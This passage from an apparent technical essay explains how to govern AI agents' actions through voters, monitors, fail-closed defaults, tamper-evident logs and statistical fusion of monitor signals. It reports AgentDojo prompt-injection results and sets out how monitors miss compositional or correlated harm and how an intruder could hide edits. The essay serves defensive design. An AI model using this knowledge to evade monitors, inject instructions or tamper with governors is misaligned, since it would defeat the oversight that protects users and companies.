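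The Executor may run code that a language model wrote, so it is the component most likely to misbehave. It isn't allowed to append a vote or a commit, so it can't approve its own actions. Policy changes also go through the log, so every component switches to the new policy at the same position in the log.

Balakrishnan and colleagues assume that the language model may propose anything, however harmful. LogAct's protection therefore depends on the Voters. If they approve the payment to the impostor, the money goes to him even if the log, the Decider and the Executor all work perfectly.

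### How each component recovers

The Decider is the easiest component to recover. Its only state is the current policy, so after a crash it loads a saved copy and reads the log from the point where that copy was saved. Two Deciders can also run at once. Both read the same votes in the same order and apply the same policy, so they append the same decision, and the Executor ignores the second copy. A company can therefore keep a spare running without needing a procedure to decide which one is in charge.

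This works only if the Decider uses nothing outside the log. A policy of following the first vote is safe, because the log fixes which vote came first. On an ordinary event bus, two governors could receive the votes in different orders and reach opposite verdicts. Deadlines are harder. Suppose each Decider aborts if the classifier takes more than two seconds by that Decider's own clock. One may abort just before the vote arrives, and the other may commit just after. To prevent this, some component would have to append the timeout to the log, so both Deciders read it at the same position.

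Running two Drivers at once is dangerous because each would query the model for the next step and propose its own action. A new Driver therefore starts by appending an entry that identifies it as the active Driver, and the old Driver shuts down when it reads that entry. If the new Driver's entry is at position 9 and the old Driver's last intention is at position 10, every component has to ignore that intention.

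A restarted Voter catches up on the log and begins voting without any such procedure. The policy requires a vote from each type of Voter, so votes from two copies of the classifier count only once.

The Executor is the hard case because its effects are outside the log. If it crashes after reading the commit for the €18,000 and before appending a result, the log doesn't show whether the bank received the instruction. Retrying the payment might send it twice. LogAct aims for at-most-once execution, so instead of retrying, the restarted Executor appends a special result reporting the restart. The Driver passes this to the model, which proposes steps to find out what happened, such as reading the bank statement. The Voters review these steps like any other intention. The old Executor may still be running slowly, so the new one also has to cut it off from the bank, unless the bank's software can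 recognise repeats.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested recovery on an agent that was computing checksums for about 2,000 folders. They stopped it after 1,184 folders because it was too slow. A recovery agent spent 31 seconds reading the log and working out what had gone wrong, then finished the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds with faster code. The test shows that a model can find where the work stopped and continue from there. It provides little evidence about half-finished payments, because repeating a checksum, unlike repeating a payment, does no harm. The recovery agent also ran under a policy that committed every intention without a vote, so no Voter checked the recovery.

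### LogAct's results on AgentDojo

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the Voters on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. They ran a model from 2024 with no Voter, then with a Voter made of fixed rules, and then with a second Voter based on a language model. For comparison, they ran a newer model with no Voter.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Average time per task |
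|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 model, no Voter | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| 2024 model, rule-based Voter | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| 2024 model, both Voters | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |
| Newer model, no Voter | 0% | 91.8% | 13.3 s |

The rules stopped nearly all the attacks, but they also blocked so many useful actions that the agent completed only about half of its harmless tasks. Adding the model-based Voter allowed the agent to complete most of the lost tasks. LogAct used this Voter only when the rules rejected an action, and the action went ahead if the Voter approved it. With both Voters, the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks was three percentage points lower than with no defence, and it took 82% longer and used 13% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The attacks that still succeeded required only a text reply, so there was no action to block.

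The 1.4% figure probably makes the rules look more effective than they are. The team got the rules by having a language model examine the 2024 model's runs on the benchmark, so the rules fit these attacks unusually well. A fairer test would use attacks that the rule-writing model had never seen.

The second Voter's result is more surprising. It let no more attacks through, even though it used the same 2024 model that had fallen for almost half the attacks and read tool outputs that could contain the planted instructions. It had an easier job than the agent because it only had to compare an action with the user's original request. But AgentDojo's attackers wrote their instructions for the agent, and an attacker who knew about the second Voter could also write instructions for it.

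The newer model did better than the defended older one on both measures and took only about a second longer. The team notes that the newer model came out after AgentDojo and may have been trained on the benchmark, so its 0% on these attacks might not hold for new ones. Still, these figures give a company that can switch to the newer model little reason to add the Voters. The figures are better evidence that Voters can protect a model that lacks such training.

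In another run, the team changed the defences while the agent was working. They added the rules after 312 seconds and the model-based Voter after 655, each time by appending a policy entry. The attacks stopped after the first change, and the agent's usefulness recovered after the second.

### Fail-open or fail-closed?

If a required signal is still missing at the deadline, a fail-open system allows the action and a fail-closed system blocks it. Copilot Studio fails open by default, which Microsoft describes as the agent assuming approval, but administrators can choose to block instead. Faramesh fails closed. If its governor crashes, runs out of time or loses its connection, it issues no permit and the action can't run. Fatmi triggered timeouts and an emergency stop 200 times, and the action never went ahead.

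A failed check can do more damage than the problem it exists to prevent, which is the main argument for failing open. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on the worldwide outage of 12 June 2025. Google's cloud passes each request through a program called Service Control, which checks permissions and usage quotas. A policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds, and the program crashed everywhere. Within 40 minutes, Google had pushed out a switch to disable the faulty check, but one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover because restarting copies of the program overloaded the database they read from. Ventrata, a Google customer, had trouble with checkout and payments. Google promised to isolate the parts of Service Control and make them fail open, so that one broken check no longer stops every request.

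That is reasonable for usage quotas, since a few hours without them costs Google little compared with an outage. Fraud checks are different. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent when the classifier has not answered, *H* the loss if it is, and *D* the cost of delaying an honest payment. Blocking costs less on average when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*.

If *H* is €18,000 and a day's delay costs €50, the company should block whenever more than about one such payment in 360 is fraudulent. If an impostor can slow the classifier down, *p* is higher, because a missing reply is then a sign of fraud. I expect few companies would prefer to fail open for the €18,000 invoice.

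Failing closed also has drawbacks, because one failed component can block the whole system. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway that sends every tool call to a classifier. If the classifier is unavailable, the gateway refuses all tool calls across the system until the classifier recovers. Even when it is working, the classifier handles one call at a time and takes about 360 milliseconds for each, which limits the system to fewer than three calls a second.

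One refusal can also make many later calls fail. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a guard that checks tool calls against formally verified rules and fails closed when it can't determine what a call would do, as with general shell commands. In the paper's medical tasks, the guard refused to let the agent register a patient, and most of the later calls then failed because the patient didn't exist.

Stopping a robot may be dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* rejects ordinary actions when a check fails, but suggests authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, removing a dangerous force or asking a person for help. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) also fails closed by default, and acknowledges that this may cause failures in time-critical operations.

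A company can set different defaults for different actions. *CAGE-1* (2026) lists several responses to missing or stale information besides blocking, including passing the case to a person, quarantining it and narrowing the action. If the classifier is down, the accounts agent could keep reading invoices and preparing payments, pay small bills to accounts it has used before, and leave the €18,000 payment to a manager. An attacker who disabled the classifier would then gain little, and most of the day's work would continue.

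A system can also fail open by accident. *AuthGuard-R* warns that a robot's controller must not run the language model's original command if the authorisation program crashes. The software that starts and supervises the robot has to treat that program as a required part of the path to the motors.

Failing closed helps only when the system detects the failure. A broken classifier that keeps publishing wrong scores with high confidence never triggers the fail-closed response. *Governed MCP* relies on a calibration check at startup and a separate set of rules to catch such a classifier. In the tests in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, the monitors were running and still missed 38.7% of violations.

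### Protecting the governor

Every action depends on the governor, so if it crashes, all the agents can stop at once, and an attacker who controls it can approve any action. To limit these risks, designers isolate the governor, run several copies of it and keep records that expose tampering.

Balakrishnan and colleagues explain why isolation is needed by considering what happens after the Voters wrongly approve a harmful intention. In the mildest case, the Executor damages something outside the system, such as a row in a database, and the log still records its actions accurately. In a worse case, the harmful code changes the Executor, which then reports false results. Someone could still discover this by comparing the log with an outside record, such as a bank statement. In the worst case, the code changes the Voters or the Decider, and every later check becomes worthless.

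To prevent the worst case, LogAct runs the Voters and the Decider under separate identities, on infrastructure that the Executor can't reach. By default, it also keeps model-based Voters away from the agent's environment, because text there could contain instructions aimed at them, so these Voters can't look up the supplier's details themselves. The separation was weaker in the AgentDojo tests than in the full design. The Voters and the Decider ran as separate processes, and the Driver shared a process with the Executor.

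Faramesh protects the tools as well. Its governor signs each permit, and a tool must refuse any request without a valid permit for that exact action. Fatmi tried calling tools directly, going through other software and reusing old permits, and reports that none of 10,000 attempts of each kind succeeded. But he also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, where coverage is one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid permit. Taken literally, this means seven attempts in 10,000 ran without one, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test injected on purpose, but doesn't explain why those would count as executions. Fatmi works at the company that makes Faramesh, so an outside test would help settle the question.

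Running several copies of the governor protects against the loss of a machine. Fatmi requires all copies serving one customer to use the same policy, since otherwise the same payment could get different verdicts from different copies. If too few copies are available to agree, the system denies or postpones the action.

Copies of a component don't protect against a fault they all share. Google had Service Control running in every region, and the same blank fields crashed it everywhere. Google now plans to roll out such changes gradually, with time to detect problems. During a gradual change, some copies have the old policy and some the new, which seems to conflict with Fatmi's requirement. A provider can meet that requirement and still make changes gradually by updating one customer at a time.

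LogAct makes the Decider easy to replace, but it then depends on the log, which Balakrishnan and colleagues assume is durable and almost always available. Whether that assumption holds depends on how a company stores the log. The version on SQLite, a small database that runs on one machine, survives a restart but not the permanent loss of the machine. The in-memory version survives neither.

The last protection is a record that reveals changes. For each decision, Faramesh stores

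*r*ᵢ = (sequence number, hash of the action, policy version, hash of the system's state, verdict, time, hash of *r*ᵢ₋₁).

Suppose someone edits record 17 to turn a "deny" into a "permit". The hash of record 17 will no longer match the one stored in record 18, so an auditor who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Fatmi calls the chain tamper-evident rather than tamper-resistant because it doesn't prevent the edit. An intruder who controls the governor could hide the edit by recomputing every later hash, so a company should regularly copy the latest hash to a place where the governor can't write. The record also shows only the decision, not whether the bank's software obeyed it.

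The company can also use these records to test a new policy on old decisions. After a fraud, it could check how many of last year's payments would have been stopped by a rule such as "hold the first payment to any new account." To do this, it has to keep the original actions and states, since the records contain only their hashes. If the classifier's score arrived too late for a decision, the stored state doesn't include it, and rerunning the decision won't show what the score would have been.

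## Which rule should combine the signals?

Suppose every signal arrives on time, and the governor has a pass from the rule checker, a 0.7 from the content classifier and a 0.4 from the detector of unusual behaviour. Whether it releases or holds the €18,000 depends on the rule that combines them. The simplest rules come from access control, where a published standard defines them exactly. The most refined one comes from military surveillance research, where engineers had to merge reports from several sensors into one decision.

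### Objections, approvals and priority

Under deny-overrides, any objection blocks the action. This rule suits hard limits. If a payment exceeds the agent's €25,000 limit, a harmless-looking email shouldn't offset the violation. Unanimous approval allows an action only when every monitor has approved it. Ferrando built both rules into AgenticRV, along with a priority order.

Deny-overrides and unanimous approval always agree if every monitor returns permit or deny, because an action that no monitor denies is one that all of them permit. The rules differ when a verdict is missing. Suppose the rule checker and the behaviour detector permit a payment, but the content classifier has crashed. Deny-overrides in its simplest form releases the payment because no monitor has denied it, while unanimous approval holds it because one approval is missing. Unanimity therefore suits actions that are hard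 to undo, but a company that uses it needs every monitor to be running whenever the agent works. In AgenticRV, the separate policy for missing verdicts probably matters more than the choice between the two rules.

XACML, the access-control language from OASIS, distinguishes two kinds of missing verdict. A rule returns NotApplicable if it doesn't cover the request, and Indeterminate if an error prevented an answer. XACML also records whether the failed rule could have returned a deny, a permit or either. Its deny-overrides rule ignores NotApplicable. If a rule that could have denied the request fails while another rule permits it, the result is Indeterminate, and the enforcement software needs a further instruction for that case. If the failed rule could only have permitted the request, the result is Permit.

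Two further XACML rules always return either permit or deny. Permit-unless-deny blocks the action if any monitor denies it and otherwise permits it, so a crashed classifier is treated as a permit. Deny-unless-permit allows the action if any monitor permits it, however many others deny it. The rule checker's pass would then release the €18,000 whatever the classifier had found in the email.

The table gives the outcome when two monitors permit an action and a third returns something else. XACML has no unanimity rule, so the unanimity column uses the ordinary meaning of the term.

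| Third monitor | Deny-overrides (XACML) | Unanimous approval | Permit-unless-deny | Deny-unless-permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies | Deny | Deny | Deny | Permit |
| Doesn't cover the action | Permit | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| Fails, might have denied | Indeterminate | Deny | Permit | Permit |

A company can get most of the effect of unanimity in XACML by nesting two combining rules. It combines the monitors with deny-overrides, then puts the result inside deny-unless-permit, which turns Indeterminate into Deny. A monitor that doesn't cover the action still can't stop it. The company usually wants this, since a rule about deleting files has no bearing on a payment.

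OASIS has changed what the rules' names mean. The older deny-overrides rule for combining whole policies, which the standard keeps for compatibility, returns Deny when a policy cannot be evaluated, but the current one can return Indeterminate. A company that upgrades without checking how its enforcement point handles Indeterminate could turn a fail-closed system into a fail-open one.

In a priority order, the most important monitor that has an answer decides. XACML's version, first-applicable, goes through the rules in the order listed and stops at the first permit or deny. It also stops if there is an error, and returns Indeterminate. A priority order suits general rules with exceptions. The accounts system might check the emergency stop first, then the fraud team's list of blocked accounts, then a manager's approval for this invoice, and only then the classifier. Later monitors needn't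 run once an earlier one has decided, which saves time. But the result can depend entirely on the order. If someone moves the manager's approval above the list of blocked accounts, a manager who believes the impostor's email can release money to an account that the fraud team has already blocked.

Under permit-overrides, any approval releases the action. LogAct's second Voter worked much like this, since its approval could release an action that the fixed rules had rejected. This rule suits a crude filter followed by a more careful check, but it lets a single overly permissive monitor release any action.

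### Counting votes

A *k*-of-*n* rule blocks an action when at least *k* of the *n* monitors flag it. When every monitor answers, blocking on one flag is deny-overrides, and blocking only when all *n* flag the action is permit-overrides. XACML has no rule between these extremes. Voting is much older than either rule, and *Measurement-based statistical fusion methods for distributed sensor networks* traces the study of simple majorities to Condorcet's eighteenth-century model of juries.

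Suppose three monitors each flag 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. Suppose also that they make their mistakes independently, which real monitors often don't. If *q* is the chance that one monitor flags an action, the chance that at least two of the three do is

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³.

If three independent monitors each flag an action with probability *q*, the chance that at least two flag it is 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³. This is 0.384 + 0.512 = 89.6% for a harmful action, where *q* is 0.8, and about 0.7% for a harmless one, where *q* is 0.05. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − (1 − *q*)³, and the chance of three is *q*³. The table applies these rates to 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful.

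| Block on | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Harmful actions blocked (of 100) | Harmless actions blocked (of 99,900) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any flag | 99.2% | 14.3% | 99 | 14,248 |
| Two flags | 89.6% | 0.7% | 90 | 724 |
| Three flags | 51.2% | 0.01% | 51 | 12 |

The two-flag rule does better on both counts than one monitor alone, which would block 80 harmful actions and 4,995 harmless ones. Blocking on any flag catches nine more harmful actions than the two-flag rule but raises about 13,500 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes a staff member five minutes to clear, the two-flag rule creates about 60 hours of work and the any-flag rule nearly 1,200.

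Deny-overrides, which blocks an action if any monitor flags it, is a natural choice for a cautious designer, and it causes few false alarms with two or three exact rules. With statistical monitors, each new one adds false alarms. Ten independent monitors, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would together flag about 40% of harmless actions. Staff who have to clear that many will probably start approving them without looking.

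### How likely is harm after two flags?

The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitors flag. Someone reviewing a flagged payment needs to know the share of flagged payments that are harmful, which also depends on how common harmful payments are.

The counts give the answer directly. Exactly two monitors flag 38.4% of harmful actions, or about 38 of the 100. They also flag 0.7125% of harmless actions, or about 712 of the 99,900. The probability of harm after exactly two flags is therefore

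38.4 / (38.4 + 711.8) ≈ 5%.

If all three monitors flag an action, the probability that it is harmful is 51.2 / (51.2 + 12.5), or about 80%. If only one flags it, the probability is 0.07%. If only two flag it, the action is still harmless about 19 times out of 20, even though each monitor is right most of the time, because there are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one.

The 5% also depends on the rate of harm. If a gang starts targeting the company and fraud reaches one payment in 100, the probability after two flags rises to about 35%, although the monitors haven't changed.

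Whether 5% is enough to block an action depends on the costs. The condition for blocking when a signal is missing, *pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, applies here too, with *p* now the probability of harm given the flags. In terms of odds, it becomes

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *D* / *H*.

With the same loss (*H*) of €18,000 and cost of delay (*D*) of €50, the governor should stop a payment only if the odds of fraud are higher than 1 to 360. One flag gives odds of about 1 to 1,409, so the payment should go out. Two flags give odds of about 1 to 19, so the governor should stop it.

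To check this, suppose all 100,000 payments are for €18,000. Blocking on two flags costs about €223,000 in missed frauds and delays. Blocking on any flag costs €727,000, nearly all from delays, and blocking on three costs €879,000, nearly all from missed frauds. With no monitors, the company would lose €1.8 million.

With the same odds and delays still costing €50, the cheapest rule depends on the size of the payment. For payments between about €930 and €70,000, the company should block on two flags. It should block larger payments on a single flag and smaller ones only on three. A fixed threshold is therefore too strict for small payments or too lax for large ones, and the governor can easily do better by using the payment amount to set the threshold.

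### Weighting the signals

Votes treat all monitors alike and ignore how strong each signal is. A weighted score uses both. The governor multiplies each signal *sᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ* and blocks the action if the total reaches a threshold *t*:

*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ ≥ *t*.

In the €18,000 invoice example, the rule checker's pass counts as 0 and *t* is 0.5. Weights of 0.2 for the rule checker, 0.5 for the classifier and 0.3 for the detector give a total of 0.35 + 0.12 = 0.47, so the governor allows the payment. If the classifier's weight is 0.6 and the rule checker's is 0.1, the total is 0.54 and the governor blocks the payment. We can't tell from the scores alone which weights are right. A 0.7 from the classifier may also mean something quite different from a 0.7 from the detector, since each team chose its own scale.

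Hand-picked weights are a fine starting point when a company has no records to learn from. But if the weights must add up to one, adding a monitor that passes nearly every payment takes weight from the others and lowers the scores of suspicious payments.

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the weights from each detector's error rates. Write *dᵢ* for monitor *i*'s detection rate and *fᵢ* for its false alarm rate. A flag is *dᵢ*/*fᵢ* times as likely on a harmful action as on a harmless one, and a pass is (1 − *dᵢ*)/(1 − *fᵢ*) times as likely. These are likelihood ratios. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after all the signals are the odds beforehand multiplied by every monitor's ratio, provided the monitors err independently. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each monitor contributes

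log(*dᵢ* / *fᵢ*) if it flags the action,

log((1 − *dᵢ*) / (1 − *fᵢ*)) if it passes it.

Let π be the share of actions that are harmful. The governor blocks the action when the sum exceeds

log((1 − π)*D* / (π*H*)).

In the example with three equal monitors, a flag multiplies the odds by 16, which adds 2.77 to the sum, using natural logarithms. A pass divides the odds by 4.75, which subtracts 1.56. The threshold for an €18,000 payment is log(999/360), or 1.02. One flag and two passes sum to −0.34, which is below the threshold, while two flags and one pass sum to 3.99, which is above it, so the rule again blocks on two flags.

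When monitors differ in accuracy, the rule can contradict a majority of them. Suppose monitor A detects 90% of harmful actions with a 1% false alarm rate, while B and C each detect 60% with a 20% false alarm rate.

| Flags from | Sum | Weighted rule | Two of three votes |
|---|---:|---|---|
| A only | 3.11 | Block | Allow |
| B and C only | −0.10 | Allow | Block |

Majority vote gives the wrong answer in both rows. A flag from A multiplies the odds by 90. Flags from both B and C multiply them by only nine, and a pass from A then divides them by more than nine.

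The sum can also include graded scores. The company then measures how often the classifier gives a score near 0.7 to frauds and to honest payments, rather than how often it flags them. Suppose it does so for 20% of frauds and 2% of honest payments, a ratio of 10. Suppose the detector gives a score near 0.4 to 30% of frauds and 3% of honest payments, also a ratio of 10. The rule checker passes 95% of frauds and 98% of honest payments, so its ratio is 0.97 and its pass is almost worthless as evidence. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, these invented rates give the €18,000 invoice, with its 0.7, 0.4 and pass, about a 9% probability of fraud. That is far above the threshold for blocking, but the payment is still probably honest, so calling the supplier would be better than refusing it outright.

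Deny-overrides is an extreme case of the same sum. As a monitor's false alarm rate approaches zero, the weight of its flag grows without limit, and no number of passes can outweigh it. A check of the €25,000 limit has almost no false alarms, because a payment over the limit breaks the rule by definition. Permit-overrides is the opposite extreme, in which a pass from a monitor that never misses outweighs everything else. So a company can reasonably give its exact rules a veto and add up the evidence from its statistical monitors.

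*Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reviews two results on when comparing likelihood ratios is the best method. Comparing them gives the lowest average loss when the loss from each outcome and the rate of harm are known, and the highest detection rate when the designer instead caps false alarms. Both results assume the monitors are fixed. Finding the best combination is much harder if the company can also adjust each monitor's threshold. An extra flag should never turn a block into a release, but 168 rules meet that requirement for four yes-or-no monitors, and 7,581 do for five. Each rule has its own best set of thresholds, and searching through them all is practical only for a few monitors.

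The independence assumption also matters a great deal, because the sum overstates the evidence when monitors repeat each other's mistakes. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends the rule to monitors with correlated errors, but using the extended rule requires knowing the correlations as well as the error rates.

### Where the error rates come from

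Chair and Varshney's rule needs each monitor's false alarm rate and detection rate, which a company may not have. False alarm rates are fairly easy to estimate, since nearly all payments are honest and a few thousand cleared ones are enough. Detection rates are harder to estimate because that takes known frauds, which are rare. If a monitor flagged 80 of 100 past frauds, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 71% and 87%.

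This uncertainty affects passes more than flags. Across that range, the contribution of a flag moves only from 2.65 to 2.86, while the contribution of a pass moves from −1.19 to −1.99. The company's files also include only the frauds that someone noticed. If the monitors helped to find them, the estimated detection rates will be too high, and passes will count too heavily as evidence against fraud.

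*Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* proposes a way to estimate the rates without any labelled cases. The method counts how often each detector agrees with the combined decision of all the others, using only the cases in which that combined decision seems reliable. With this method, nobody would have to investigate old payments to set up a governor. But because it measures agreement, a monitor that catches a kind of fraud most of the others miss will appear to be raising false alarms and will lose weight.

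When the monitors' individual rates are unknown, counting flags is a reasonable fallback. *Energy-efficient Decision Fusion for Distributed Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2018) describes sensors scattered over an area. Each sensor's detection rate depends on its distance from the target, whose location is unknown, so the system counts how many sensors report a detection. A governor facing a new kind of attack is in a similar position, because its designers can't tell in advance which monitors will be good at detecting it.

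The rate of harm, π, is often the hardest number to find. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices* (2015) combines four monitors, of writing style, app use, web browsing and location, to judge whether the person using a phone is its owner. It uses Chair and Varshney's rule but notes that in practice nobody knows how often a phone is in the wrong hands. It therefore sets the threshold by fixing an error rate, such as the share of false alarms.

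Yes-or-no signals may not be able to meet a false alarm cap exactly. In the example with three equal monitors, the available false alarm rates are 14.3%, 0.7% and 0.01%. A company that can tolerate 5% has to choose the 0.7% rule, which blocks on two flags, and give up detections that the cap would have allowed. It could use up the rest of the 5% by also blocking a random 32% of the actions with one flag, which would raise the detection rate from 89.6% to 92.6%. But few companies would want to tell a supplier that its payment was held up by a random draw. Graded scores are a better remedy because they let the governor set the threshold almost anywhere.

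### When a task has many steps

An agent may take dozens of actions to finish one task. Suppose the governor stops the task the first time it flags a step. If each harmless step has a false alarm rate *a*, and the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in *K* harmless steps is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*K*.

Rates that look small for one step grow quickly. The next table applies the formula to the three voting rules.

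| Block a step on | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any flag | 14.3% | 78.5% | Nearly 100% |
| Two flags | 0.7% | 7.0% | 51.7% |
| Three flags | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The two-flag rule was the best choice for single payments, but it would interrupt about half of all harmless tasks with 100 steps. To interrupt only 5% of them, the governor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05% per step. In practice the flags in one task are rarely independent. If an unusual account number triggers a false alarm, it will probably trigger another when it comes up again, so the alarms cluster in fewer tasks. Even so, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in a task can be as high as *K* times *a*.

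The company might accept these interruptions if checking more steps caught much more harm. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit on what it can gain. Let *TVᵢ* (for total variation distance) measure how different step *i* looks in harmful and harmless tasks. It is the largest gap between detection rate and false alarm rate that any monitor could achieve from that step alone. If the system raises an alarm whenever any step is flagged, then for the task as a whole

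false alarm rate ≤ *a*₁ + … + *a_K*,

detection rate ≤ (*a*₁ + … + *a_K*) + (*TV*₁ + … + *TV_K*).

The first line holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. In a harmful task, the chance of flagging step *i* is at most *aᵢ* + *TVᵢ*, and adding these up gives the second line.

Suppose a task has *K* = 20 steps, each harmful step looks almost normal, so that *TVᵢ* is 1%, and the monitor's false alarm rate *a* is 0.5% per step. The system then flags up to 10% of harmless tasks and catches at most 30% of harmful ones. The company can loosen the threshold to catch more, but most of the increase comes from flagging more steps of every kind. Hu and Wang note that once *a* reaches about 1/*K*, the system flags roughly 63% of harmless tasks if their steps are independent. If some step of the harmful task is plainly suspicious,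 its *TVᵢ* is large and the limit hardly restricts detection.

The limit doesn't apply to a monitor that evaluates the steps together. Suppose the company requires approval for payments over €3,000, and the accounts agent makes ten payments of €2,900 to the same new account in a week. Each payment looks like an ordinary bill, but a monitor that adds up payments per account would flag the pattern, because honest suppliers rarely send ten such bills in a week. In Hu and Wang's terms, the difference between harmful and harmless tasks can be large for the whole sequence even when it is tiny at every step. For harm that builds up over a task, the company is better off adding a monitor that evaluates many steps together than another that evaluates single steps.

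### Setting the threshold from data

A company may simply want a guarantee such as "the system will interrupt no more than 5% of harmless tasks". Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show how to choose a threshold that meets such a guarantee without knowing how the scores are distributed. A separate model scores a language model's output as it appears, with low scores meaning danger, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. This is an any-flag rule over steps, but they set λ by counting false alarms over whole sequences, so the count already includes the increase in false alarms as *K* grows.

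The method needs a set of past sequences that people or a trusted model have labelled safe or unsafe. With *n* safe sequences and a limit ε on false alarms, it picks the highest λ for which

(*number of safe sequences flagged* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε.

With 199 safe sequences and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. The +1 terms in the formula correct for the small sample. With fewer than 19 safe sequences, no threshold can meet a 5% limit, even one that flags none of them.

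This keeps the false alarm rate within 5% on average over the possible sets of past sequences, so an unlucky set can still give a higher rate. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version that replaces the simple count with a statistical upper bound on the true rate. If the company wants 90% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the threshold can flag at most four of the 199. The threshold must be lower to meet this limit, so it also misses more unsafe sequences.

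They tested both versions on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant the final answer was wrong. The solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. For comparison, they ran two versions of the e-valuator, an earlier method that trains a separate estimator for each step and tests the accumulated evidence. The single threshold kept false alarms within the limit for both models, but one version of the e-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. The e-valuators caught more of the wrong answers, but much later than the single threshold, which raised its alarms about halfway through a solution on average. For an agent that acts as it goes, an early alarm may be more useful than a few extra detections.

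The quality of the score made a larger difference than the choice of method. On FineHarm, a collection of harmful and harmless exchanges, the scoring model had trained on similar data, and the monitors caught nearly all of the harmful ones. On Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people try to provoke harmful answers, the monitors used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and caught fewer than 80%. The team also tried a signal that needs no separate scoring model, the probabilities that Mistral had assigned to the words it wrote. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, the monitors caught about half of the wrong answers using this signal and more than 90% using a dedicated scoring model. Calibration kept false alarms within the limit in each case, but monitors with a weak signal still missed a large share of the failures.

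A 5% limit may also be far too loose. On 99,900 harmless payments it allows 4,995 interruptions, about seven times as many as the two-flag rule. The company still has to choose the limit based on its costs and volume of work, because the method only ensures that the threshold meets the limit.

Schirmer and colleagues tested one score at a time and left combining several signals to future work. A governor could use Chair and Varshney's sum as the score, with the sign reversed, and calibrate its threshold in the same way. The false alarm limit would then hold even if the weights were wrong or the monitors shared some mistakes, because the method makes no assumptions about how a score is produced. Bad weights would instead lead to fewer detections. The company would need one set of past cases for the weights and a separate one for the threshold, because a threshold looks better than it is on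 the cases used to set the weights.

The method can cap missed detections instead. The company then counts the unsafe sequences that a threshold misses and picks the lowest threshold that stays within the limit. With 100 known frauds and a 5% limit, the threshold may miss at most four. This worked in the mathematics tests, but a tight limit led to many false alarms, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5's mostly correct solutions.

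Both kinds of limit assume that future cases will resemble past ones. This is often a fair assumption for false alarms, because honest suppliers have no reason to change how they write. But a cap on missed frauds assumes that the next fraud will resemble the last 100, and fraudsters will change their methods as soon as the old ones stop working.

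## What if the monitors make the same mistakes?

Monitors can be independent in two senses. They can run as separate services, so that one can crash or be replaced without disturbing the others. Or their errors can be statistically independent, so that one monitor's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Voting relies on statistical independence, and so do Chair and Varshney's weights, but running the monitors separately doesn't provide it. Three copies of one fraud classifier, for instance, will all give an email the same score, even if they run as separate services.

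The statistical condition has to hold among harmful actions and among harmless ones taken separately. For two monitors A and B, it requires

P(A and B both miss | harmful) = P(A misses | harmful) × P(B misses | harmful),

and the same for false alarms on harmless actions. Across all payments mixed together, two good monitors will often flag the same ones, because both react to fraud. That kind of agreement is harmless.

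### Three flags with the weight of one

With independent errors, flags from all three monitors made harm about 80% likely. Now suppose the monitors are effectively copies, each still with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. All three flag the same 80 of the 100 harmful actions and the same 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so the probability of harm after three flags is

80 / (80 + 4,995) ≈ 1.6%.

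If the monitors make the same mistakes, the second and third flags add no information. The governor should still delay an €18,000 payment, because odds of 1 to 62 are well above the threshold of 1 to 360. But it should allow a €1,000 payment, because a delay that costs €50 is justified only if the odds exceed 1 to 20. A governor that assumed the monitors were independent would block the €1,000 payment.

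Shared misses do more harm. If three monitors each miss 20% of frauds independently, all three will miss the same fraud only 0.8% of the time. Three copies of one monitor all miss the same 20%. A company that blocks whenever any monitor raises a flag would then miss one fraud in five, rather than the one in 125 it would expect if it assumed the monitors were independent.

Most real monitors fall somewhere between these extremes. If two monitors each err with probability *e*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), both err with probability

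*e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*).

If two monitors each have an error rate *e* of 5%, both are wrong at once 0.25% of the time when their errors are independent, 1.2% when the correlation ρ is 0.2, and 2.6% when ρ is 0.5. Even a weak correlation matters when errors are rare, because the rate for independent errors, *e*², is so small.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

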